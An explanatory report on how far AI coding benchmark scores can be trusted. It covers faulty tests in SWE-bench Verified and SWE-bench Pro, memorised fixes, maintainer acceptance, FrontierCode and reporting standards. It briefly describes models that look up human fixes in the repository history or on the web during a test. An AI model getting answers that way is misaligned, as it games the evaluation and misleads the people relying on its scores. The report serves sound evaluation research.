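The main uncertainty is how high the success rate on similar problems would be. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once, and 49 out of 50 is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. Some of the experts had used AI tools to work out their answers, so the researchers can't rule out a leak. But leaked answers are unlikely to explain nearly all the results, because the 50 problems came from so many contributors.

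The models had memorised a lot of physics. Without web access, they could reproduce formulas from specialist papers that a person would have to look up. This is a useful kind of memory, because the model still has to adapt the formulas correctly to solve a changed problem.

The score supports a strong claim about concrete calculations with known methods, but it doesn't show that a model can do a physicist's whole job, because the experts had already chosen the questions and made sure each had a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues found in their own work that current models are still poor at deciding which questions are worth asking.

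## How SWE-bench Verified was adopted, relied on and withdrawn

The physicists found their own mistakes by rechecking problems that a strong model had apparently got wrong. Coding benchmarks rarely get that kind of check because software marks the answers. AI developers compared their models on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, for about 18 months. Then OpenAI, which had put the benchmark together, looked closely at the tasks that models kept failing.

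### How a task works

Open-source projects keep public lists of issues, which are bug reports and requests for changes. To resolve an issue, a developer proposes a change to the code, usually with new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. SWE-bench, created in 2023, consists of test items made from these records in 12 Python projects.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark tests a model. The model gets the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Software then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model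 never sees the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass.

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. The reference fix, the change a person originally wrote, replaces one symbol in the patterns that usernames must match.

The original SWE-bench had many faulty tasks. Some tests demanded details that the issue never mentioned, and others failed on certain computers whatever the model did. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 196 of the 500 tasks would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

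GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified with the same supporting software. The score may have risen partly because the reviewers kept easier tasks, but some of the rise probably came from removing faulty tasks that no model could have passed. If so, those tasks had been making models look less capable than they were.

### A standard figure in launches

SWE-bench Verified scores soon became a regular part of launch posts and sales decks, according to Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found companies routinely use outside benchmark scores to choose models. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* describes American and Chinese developers competing for small leads.

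Small differences in score meant little unless the models were tested under the same conditions. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% with a minimal set-up that gives it only a command line, but 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Developers also left out tasks that wouldn't run reliably on their computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. These omissions seem to have mattered much less. Epoch AI calculates in its *SWE-bench Verified* that leaving out 16 tasks changed GPT-5 Mini's score by 0.1 points.

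The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, more slowly than before. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limits or to faults in the tasks.

### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI picked out the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

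In 49 of these, the tests were too strict about how the model wrote its fix. One issue was a request for a tool called pyreverse to read Python's type hints, which label the kind of data a program expects. The tests try to load a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. A model can fix the problem and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the issue hadn't asked for. In one, a developer on SymPy, a maths library, had fixed three bugs in one function with a single change. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. The other seven tasks had various other faults.

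The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where faults should be most common. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, and it is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

The way OpenAI chose the tasks also limited the kinds of fault it could find. Tests that are too strict show up among failed tasks because they reject good fixes, but most tests that are lenient enough to accept bad fixes would be among the tasks that o3 solved every time.

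Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so other people can't check them. The Decoder adds that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to withdraw the benchmark, since leaked tasks can inflate its rivals' scores. But OpenAI was discrediting its own benchmark, and it reported that its own model had also been exposed to leaked tasks.

### Models that knew the fixes

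OpenAI first noticed the leaks when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new setting named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had "maybe added" this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2. It had evidently learned about later versions of Django, perhaps from the release notes. That knowledge helps people build websites with Django, but it wouldn't help a model add a feature that nobody has written yet.

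OpenAI then tested three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for memorisation. GPT-5 was given each task's description, reference fix and tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw details out of the model being tested. A language model also checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the task text. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* also reports signs of memorisation, from tests such as asking models which file needs changing when they have seen only the issue.

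The probe shows exposure, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled or how many points this added. Its published examples also differ in how much the memory would have helped:

- Gemini knew only the task's identification number and produced the fix for the username bug, down to the line numbers. That would solve the task.
- GPT-5.2 recalled the new condition for a fix to Django's login code but put it earlier in the function than the reference does. There it could turn away valid users on sites that identify people by something other than a username.
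- Claude quoted a comment and a few lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. But those are the lines that the fix deletes, so any model attempting the task would have them in front of it anyway.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified in April 2026, Anthropic tried to measure how memorisation affected scores. A Claude-based checker compared each of a model's fixes with the reference fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it, ignoring any overlap that a competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then dropped every task the checker flagged for any of the models, which removed 8% to 15% of each of three SWE-bench benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points.

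Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, which is reasonable for most of the lead. The check is less informative about the level of the score, because it looks for fixes that resemble the reference. If a model remembered only the name `edit_only` and wrote the rest of the code itself, the check might miss it. The check can also flag recall that wasn't needed to solve the task. In one task, Mythos Preview seemed to recall the reference fix only after it had worked out and tested its own solution.

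### The highest score a clean model should get

A model that solves every sound task and fails all 82 faulty ones passes 418 of 500, or 83.6%. If models failed all the faulty tasks, the best model at the time of the audit, which scored 80.9%, would have failed only about 14 sound tasks. The best model six months earlier would have failed about 43. The top score rose by just six points in that time, but the number of sound tasks failed would have fallen by two thirds.

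The assumption is too simple, since models do pass some faulty tasks. If the 80.9% model had passed 31 of them, as GPT-5.2 apparently did, it would have failed about 44 sound tasks. So the same score could come from a model that solved nearly all the sound tasks or from one that still failed dozens of them.

Scores have since gone far above 83.6%. For a model with score *s*, the smallest possible number of faulty tasks it passed is:

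**82 − 500 × (1 − *s*)**

The table applies this to Mythos Preview and to the three best results that Vals AI had recorded by 1 September 2026.

| Model | Score (%) | Tasks failed | Faulty tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9 | about 30 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 19 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4 | 18 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | 15 | 67 |

Memorization is an obvious explanation for passing a faulty task, but a model could also pass one honestly. OpenAI's reviewers described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a very good programmer might still solve some of them. A model that studies pylint's code might guess that a function for getting annotations should be called `get_annotation`. One that checks SymPy's function thoroughly might find and fix all three bugs. It's much harder to see how a model would arrive at `edit_only`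 without having come across it.

A model might also look up the answer during the test. Projects record every change to their code, so a model can find the human fix if its copy includes later changes. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks internet access. Vals AI ran its tests in isolated environments but doesn't say in its description whether it deleted the history.

Without OpenAI's verdicts on the individual tasks, outsiders can't tell how much models were relying on memory and how much they had become better at inferring what a project wants. With the verdicts, an evaluator could score the 82 faulty tasks separately and compare the results with scores on similar faulty tasks from after the models' training. Models should also do well on the newer tasks if they had become better at inferring what a project wants, but fail most of them if they were relying on memory.

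Vals AI has stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models because the scores are so close to the top, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". The benchmark can still distinguish between weaker models. In the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, one of SWE-bench's creators accepts that it is saturated at 93.9% but says that models below that level still have room to improve. A model that scores 75% passes about 209 more tasks than GPT-4o, which scored 33.2%, and the 82 known faults are too few to explain that difference.

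### The replacement had the same problem

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its 731 public tasks tend to need larger changes across several files. Bing Liu, Scale AI's head of research, told Tessl that the weaknesses OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified were among the main reasons for building it. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete reference fix from memory.

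The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. It published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher then judged 200 of them to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation less than five months after making it.

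This audit also examined the models' attempts. Most of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, or instructions that were incomplete or misleading, but some had tests lenient enough to let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

A ceiling for SWE-bench Pro should therefore not subtract the lenient tasks, since a model can pass those without a proper fix. That leaves about 170 broken tasks to subtract by the agents' count, or 180 by the engineers', which gives a ceiling of 75% to 77%. The best model scored a few points above that, so it must have passed at least 26 tasks that a good fix would normally fail. Anthropic had also seen signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro.

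Faulty tests can't explain the whole rise, though. The gain of 57 points amounts to about 417 tasks. Even if models had gone from failing all 249 broken tasks to passing them all, at least 168 of the extra passes came from tasks that the engineers hadn't counted as broken. Models may have passed some of those tasks from memory.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A project's maintainers can reject a fix that passes every test. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and "main" is the official version of the code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

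The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still 24.2 points higher on average than their acceptance rates (standard error 2.7 points). About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to accept. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, and the maintainers accepted just over a third of the passing changes.

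They rejected some changes because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which means the tests had been too lenient. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests weren't meant to check for those problems, so these rejections mainly show that a change can pass the tests without being ready to use.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different now.

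The 31 changes that failed the tests don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit. They covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers would have accepted a failed change in only one of them, but one in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. Maintainers may also reject working code for its style, so their standard differs from the audit's. METR's three projects don't include Django, pylint or SymPy, which supplied OpenAI's published examples of faulty tests.

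Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around what maintainers would merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers list the faults that would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and other solutions earn points for qualities such as readable code.

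FrontierCode's makers took steps against all the faults found in SWE-bench. Each task's author tried to pass the tests with a deliberately bad solution, to catch tests that were too lenient, and wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference, to catch tests that were too strict. A language model can adjust the tests when a correct solution uses a different function name, which would have prevented the `get_annotation` problem. Cognition keeps the tasks private to limit leaks. Models can also search the web during a test, so version 1.1 gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

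In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best FrontierCode score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Vals AI gives the same model 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified. FrontierCode's tasks are both harder and more strictly marked, so the difference doesn't show how much of the model's other work a maintainer would reject.

FrontierCode's strictness could also make models look worse than they are. In one task, a single function must print all of a program's warnings. Opus 4.8 tended to print the first line of a long warning with the new function and the rest directly. The output is the same, but this could cause trouble if someone later changed the function. Opus 4.8 gets zero for this, although a human developer would probably receive a comment and correct it in a minute.

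Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer marking errors than in SWE-bench Pro, but elsewhere in the post they apply this figure only to wrong solutions that pass. The tasks are private, so outsiders have little means of checking the figure.

### How the errors combine

Memorised fixes raise a score, strict tests lower it and lenient tests raise it. Let *C* be the number of tasks for which the model can write a correct fix by itself, *R* the number of those that the tests would wrongly reject, *A* the number of wrong fixes that they accept, and *M* the number of extra passes that come from memory. With *n* tasks:

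**score = (*C* − *R* + *A* + *M*)/*n***

A hypothetical model can correctly fix 400 of 500 issues, or 80%. The tests would reject 60 of its correct fixes, but the model has memorized the unstated detail the tests require in 30 of these tasks, so it passes them. The tests also accept 40 wrong fixes. Its score is (400 − 60 + 30 + 40)/500, or 82%.

The total is close to the true 80% only because the errors happen to cancel. Repairing only the strict tests would reduce *R* and *M* to zero and raise the score to 88%, while repairing only the lenient ones would lower it to 74%.

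Strict tests also favor models that remember the projects' later code, because that memory lets them pass tests that even a very good model could otherwise fail. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that programmed perfectly but had never seen that code might score about 84%, while a slightly worse one that remembered the right names could score well over 90%. Among the top-scoring models, the faulty tasks may therefore reward exposure to the code more than skill.

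New tasks would reduce *M*, but they wouldn't correct *R* or *A*.

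## Reporting one benchmark without overstating it

SWE-bench Verified had been a standard coding benchmark for about 18 months before OpenAI published an account of its faulty tests and leaked fixes. Both the benchmark's author and the evaluator can report such information alongside a score. The author knows which ability the items should test and where the items came from. The evaluator runs a model on the benchmark and knows the settings, the checks and their results. A developer that tests its own model on somebody else's benchmark is also an evaluator.

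### What the author should state

A benchmark's description should start with the ability it tests and what it leaves out. Bean and colleagues put this first in the checklist from their review. For the 500-question maths benchmark in the earlier examples, the author might write: "These questions test whether a model can solve school algebra problems that take several steps and have one numerical answer. They do not cover geometry, proofs or problems with missing information." If experts disagree about how to define an ability, it helps to state what doesn't count as that ability, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. An ability with several parts needs a separate score for each.

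The author should also say what else the items require, such as a particular answer format. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately or letting the model try again, which shows how many points the model loses because of the format. They also recommend checking the software that extracts the answer from the model's text.

Readers also need to know where the items came from. Under the checklist, authors who adapt an older benchmark should explain their changes and compare models' scores on both versions.

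Scores also depend on whether the benchmark's author used models to choose the questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that can each solve half of a large pool of questions. If the author keeps only questions that the first model solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second 0%, although they do equally well on the full pool. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. This makes the test hard, but it also puts those five models at a disadvantage against any model not used in the selection.

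Authors usually find more faults after publication, so the description needs a dated list of them and a version number that changes when somebody corrects an item. Models' results on individual items can show where to look. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, uses a measure from school testing:

**discrimination of an item = correlation between models' results on that item and their total scores on all the other items**

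On a good item, models that do well on the rest of the benchmark are more likely to be right, so the correlation between getting the item right and the score on the rest is well above zero. In results from 66 models on MMLU, one item had a correlation of 0.84, while two others were close to zero or below it. A correlation that low could come from a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question, or a leaked item whose answer some of the weaker models had memorised. But the measure doesn't work on an item that every model gets right, so it would miss many coding tasks with lenient tests.

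### Limiting leaks

An author has several ways to keep items out of training data and should state which ones they used.

The easiest way to guard against training on a benchmark, or to detect it, is to put a marker string, often called a canary, in every file. The string is a long random sequence of characters. Developers can search their training data for it and drop any document that contains it. Evaluators can give a model the first half and see whether it produces the rest. Nobody could guess the rest, so a correct completion means that the model trained on a document containing the string, but that document might only have been a discussion of the benchmark. The marker also misses questions that people have copied to a quiz site, reworded or translated, because those copies don't include it.

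Authors can also publish the items in an encrypted file with the password beside it. Anyone can open the file, but a program that collects web pages gets only meaningless characters. This prevents accidental collection, but it doesn't stop a developer who wants the items, and it fails if anyone posts a decrypted copy.

A held-back set gives more protection. The author splits the items at random, publishes one part and keeps the other private. Because the split is random, a model that does much better on the public part either was exposed to those items or scored higher by chance. Both parts have to be large. With 250 items in each and a score of 66%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, so the author could detect only inflation of more than about eight points.

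Some organisations keep the whole test private. In 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Wohnig and colleagues object that with private benchmarks, everyone has to trust the owner's choice of items and marking. They propose that the owner first publish a hash of each test, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. When the owner later releases some of the items, outsiders can check that they match the code. In each round the owner would replace a fixed share of the items, publish the old ones and never use them for new scores. The team has built a prototype. However, a hash shows only that the items haven't changed, and they could have been bad from the start.

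The author should also say in advance when people should stop using the benchmark. One simple rule would be to stop ranking models on it once they fail fewer items than the number known to be faulty, though this works only if somebody keeps looking for faults. For SWE-bench Verified, with 82 known faults in 500 tasks, that means stopping once scores pass 83.6%.

### What the evaluator should state

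The evaluator's report should name the exact versions of the model and the benchmark. The benchmark's name alone is often too vague. For example, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a shared system for reporting results, traces the statement that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH to a test by Artificial Analysis that used MATH-500, a subset of the benchmark.

The next details to report are the test settings: the instructions, the number of worked examples and attempts, the temperature, the limit on answer length, and any tools or internet access. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares two common ways of testing models on ARC-Challenge. In one, the model sees the question with lettered options and chooses a letter. In the other, the model sees only the question, and software checks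 which option the model assigns the highest probability. Mistral 7B scored 72.4% with the letters and 50.1% without them, while Falcon 7B scored 25.9% with them and 40.2% without. Mistral's lead was therefore either 46.5 points or 9.9, depending on a choice that many reports leave out. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may be less sensitive to this choice.

The averaging method can also affect the score. MMLU's 57 subjects have different numbers of questions, and averaging over subjects instead of questions changes the score by several points.

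Some evaluators try several prompts to get the best performance out of a model. This is reasonable if they want to know the most it can do, but the best of 20 prompts will look better than a typical one partly by luck. The guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators record each change, the reason for it and its effect. If software or another model marks the answers, the guide also recommends comparing a sample of the marks with human marking.

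After the score and its uncertainty, the evaluator should report the checks for exposure, the perturbation test and any results on fresh items. The evaluator should include checks that found nothing and say what they could have missed. An evaluator who searched only for exact copies should say so, because readers may otherwise assume the search also covered paraphrases. The report should end by stating which of the four claims from the first section the evidence supports: the score on these items, the likely score on similar items, the named ability and usefulness in practice.

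### Two ways to report 66%

Here is a misleading report of the 500-question example:

> The model scored 66% on a leading maths benchmark, so it can reason mathematically.

The first half is true, but the second half jumps from the first claim to the third. A sound report takes more space:

> Model A (version of 1 October 2026) answered 330 of the 500 questions correctly, or 66%. We asked each question once, at temperature 0, with up to 8,000 tokens per answer and no worked examples, tools or internet access. The 95% interval of 62% to 70% allows for luck in the choice of questions but not for leaked questions. The model was probably trained on some of them. When we gave it the first 60% of each question, it completed 90 of the 500 word for word. When we changed the numbers in the questions, its score fell by 6 points (95% interval 3 to 9) to 60%. An older model, released before the benchmark,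 scored the same on both versions, give or take 3 points. On 500 new questions of the same kind and difficulty, Model A scored 60% (95% interval 56% to 64%), which is our best estimate for similar questions. We did not test other kinds of maths or any practical use, so these results do not show that the model reasons well in general or that it could mark homework.

This report supports the first claim at 66% and the second at about 60%, and lists the other two as untested. The evidence for inflation comes from several checks, because the new questions alone would be weak evidence.

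Now suppose that the evaluator reworded the questions instead of changing the numbers, found no drop, and had no new questions. The 66%, the settings and the completion check stay in the report, but the rest changes:

> When we reworded the questions, the model scored 66% again (a change of 0 points, give or take 3). It may still have memorised the answers, because a model can recognise a reworded question. We did not test it on new questions, other kinds of maths or any practical use.

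The evidence now fully supports only the first claim. But the evaluator has no estimate of how much the score is inflated, and the inflation could be zero, so it would be wrong to call the score contaminated and therefore worthless.

A gap of zero would be more informative if the evaluator had changed the numbers in the questions so that every answer was different. If the changed questions were equally hard, the result would then suggest that memorised answers had inflated the score by no more than about three points.

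### When a second benchmark helps

To support the third claim, an evaluator needs evidence from other tests of the same ability. A second benchmark is most useful when it covers a part of the ability that the first one misses.

Models can rank very differently on two parts of the same ability. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on long inputs and compared their rankings on seven kinds of task, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between two kinds of task was 0.64 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but the correlation between finding a passage in a long text and understanding a large body of code was only 0.07. A company that wants a model to work on large software projects would learn very little from a passage-finding score, and a second test of passage-finding probably wouldn't help.

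But the overall ranking hardly changed when the researchers left out any one of the seven. An extra test can provide a lot of information about one skill while adding little to an average, so evaluators should report the scores separately.

High agreement between two benchmarks is harder to interpret, because both may measure the same ability well or both may have leaked to the same models. The second benchmark repeats the first one's weakness if it takes questions from the same websites or older benchmarks, or marks answers in the same faulty way. SWE-bench Pro had new tasks, but it still used tests that rejected good fixes. Averaging the scores doesn't remove a shared error. If both scores are six points too high, their average is too, even though its error bar is narrower.

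### What the main proposals require

Several groups have proposed what people should publish with a benchmark or a score. Bean and colleagues' checklist covers the design of a new benchmark. BenchmarkCards is a standard form for describing an existing benchmark, and a related tool fills it in automatically from papers and online catalogues.

NIST's guidance on running automated benchmarks (AI 800-2) still appears to be a draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The International Network's guide, which builds on it, still linked to the draft in July. In November NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers a different kind of evaluation that measures how much AI helps people do something.

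The position paper on item-level data recommends that evaluators publish the model's response to every item by default. Ganhotra proposes that coding leaderboards require an audit trail for every score, including scores on companies' own internal benchmarks.

| Proposal | Who has to act | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues' checklist | Benchmark authors | A definition of the ability and its limits, checks for unrelated demands, representative items, the history of reused items | The settings and results of later tests by other people |
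| BenchmarkCards | Benchmark authors, or software | A standard description of how the benchmark was built, how it is scored and its limitations | Individual models' results and settings |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | Organisations that test models | Clear objectives, a suitable benchmark, a sound procedure, analysis and reporting | Other kinds of evaluation; following it is voluntary |
| Item-level release | Evaluators and benchmark authors | Every item, the test conditions, each response and its score | A statement of which claims the score supports |
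| Ganhotra's audit trail | Publishers of coding scores | What reviewers checked and removed, unstated requirements in the tests, leak checks, remaining uncertainty, a second score on any cleaner subset | A definition of the ability |

Before anyone could add Ganhotra's second score for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI would have to publish its verdicts on the individual tasks.

Item-level data can reveal problems that no summary would. The position paper's example is a set of 1,000 puzzles that test simple deduction. In one, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must work out what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models got them right, puzzles with the same answer mostly ended up together. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models seem to have favoured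 certain animals as answers, so their scores partly reflected that habit instead of deduction.

These proposals focus much more on how to run and document a test than on what to conclude from it. The International Network's guide excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. In a comment on NIST's draft, researchers at Princeton University argue that evaluators should aim to measure reliability as well as accuracy. A model that solves the same 330 questions on every run is more consistent than one that solves a different 330 each time, but both would score 66%.

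### Objections to fuller reporting

The most common objection is cost. The position paper replies that evaluators already have the model's responses, so they only need to convert, check and upload the files, not rerun the test. It introduces an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to show that this is feasible. The reply is good for item-level release but poor for fresh items, which take real work to write. Biderman and colleagues add that testing commercial models is expensive and that the cost falls hardest on independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible. A small team can still list its settings and say which checks it skipped.

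A second worry is that releasing items and responses will cause more leaks. The position paper argues that developers could use the released items to filter their training data, and outsiders could use them to check whether developers had done so. The filtering argument looks weak because the usual filters removed few semantic duplicates in Spiesberger and colleagues' tests. Releasing responses could also make leaks worse, since it would put hundreds of differently worded solutions to the same problem online, and varied wording can help a model reproduce a memorised answer even after the question is changed.

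The paper's other suggestions are better. Evaluators could hold some items back, give access only to verified researchers, or wait for a fixed period before releasing anything. They could also publish a table showing which items each model got right or wrong, listed by number without the questions. Readers could use it to compare two models item by item and find items with low discrimination, while a model trained on the table could memorise only the numbers.

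Developers with confidential training data can search it for test items without releasing it, then publish how many they found, the matching rule they used, and the model's scores with and without those items. OpenAI and Meta have published such estimates for earlier models. Outsiders have to trust the developer's search, so it is worth also running checks that need only the model's answers.

### What people report now

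Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and looked for the few settings needed to repeat each test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. The temperature was missing for 93.9% and the limit on answer length for 95.6%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, they had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

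Documentation of the benchmarks looked just as thin, with a median of 10.7% of the 28 fields filled in, or about three. This figure probably understates how much benchmark authors documented. The researchers took much of the information from automatically generated cards, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. For the rest, those fields stayed empty even if the original papers contained the information. Some of the missing settings may likewise have been described in long developer reports that never reached the database, though a reader who relies on leaderboards still won't see them.

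Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so readers can rarely check one source against another. Among those pairs, the sources disagreed by more than 5% in either 7.2% or 51.9% of cases, depending on how the researchers grouped the results. The 5% threshold does not account for chance, and on a contest with 30 questions, a difference of two answers exceeds it.

Recent launch announcements mention memorisation. Ganhotra reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's SWE-bench Pro score with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a footnote to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic mentioned that its checks had flagged some of the problems in three SWE-bench benchmarks. Neither remark, as Ganhotra quotes it, includes the number of points to subtract. Anthropic went further in its system card for Claude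 Mythos Preview, where it removed the flagged tasks and compared the models again.

The same announcements include scores that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not say what the benchmark contains or how it was vetted.

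### Whether warnings change readers' minds

Fuller reports help only if readers use them. Reuel and colleagues offer a plain-language view for people such as regulators. When the prompting details are missing, it displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The 12 technical and policy specialists they interviewed gave mostly positive feedback, and one policy specialist said the system saved a huge amount of time.

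These interviews show that some specialists like having the information in one place, but the interviews didn't measure whether it helped anyone judge a model more accurately. A better test would randomly give people either the short report of the 66% or the long one, then ask them to predict the model's results on new questions and a practical task. Researchers could compare these predictions with the model's actual results, much as Vafa and colleagues did with single answers. The test would need to include some models whose scores are sound, because a warning that made people distrust every score would lead them to underestimate those models.
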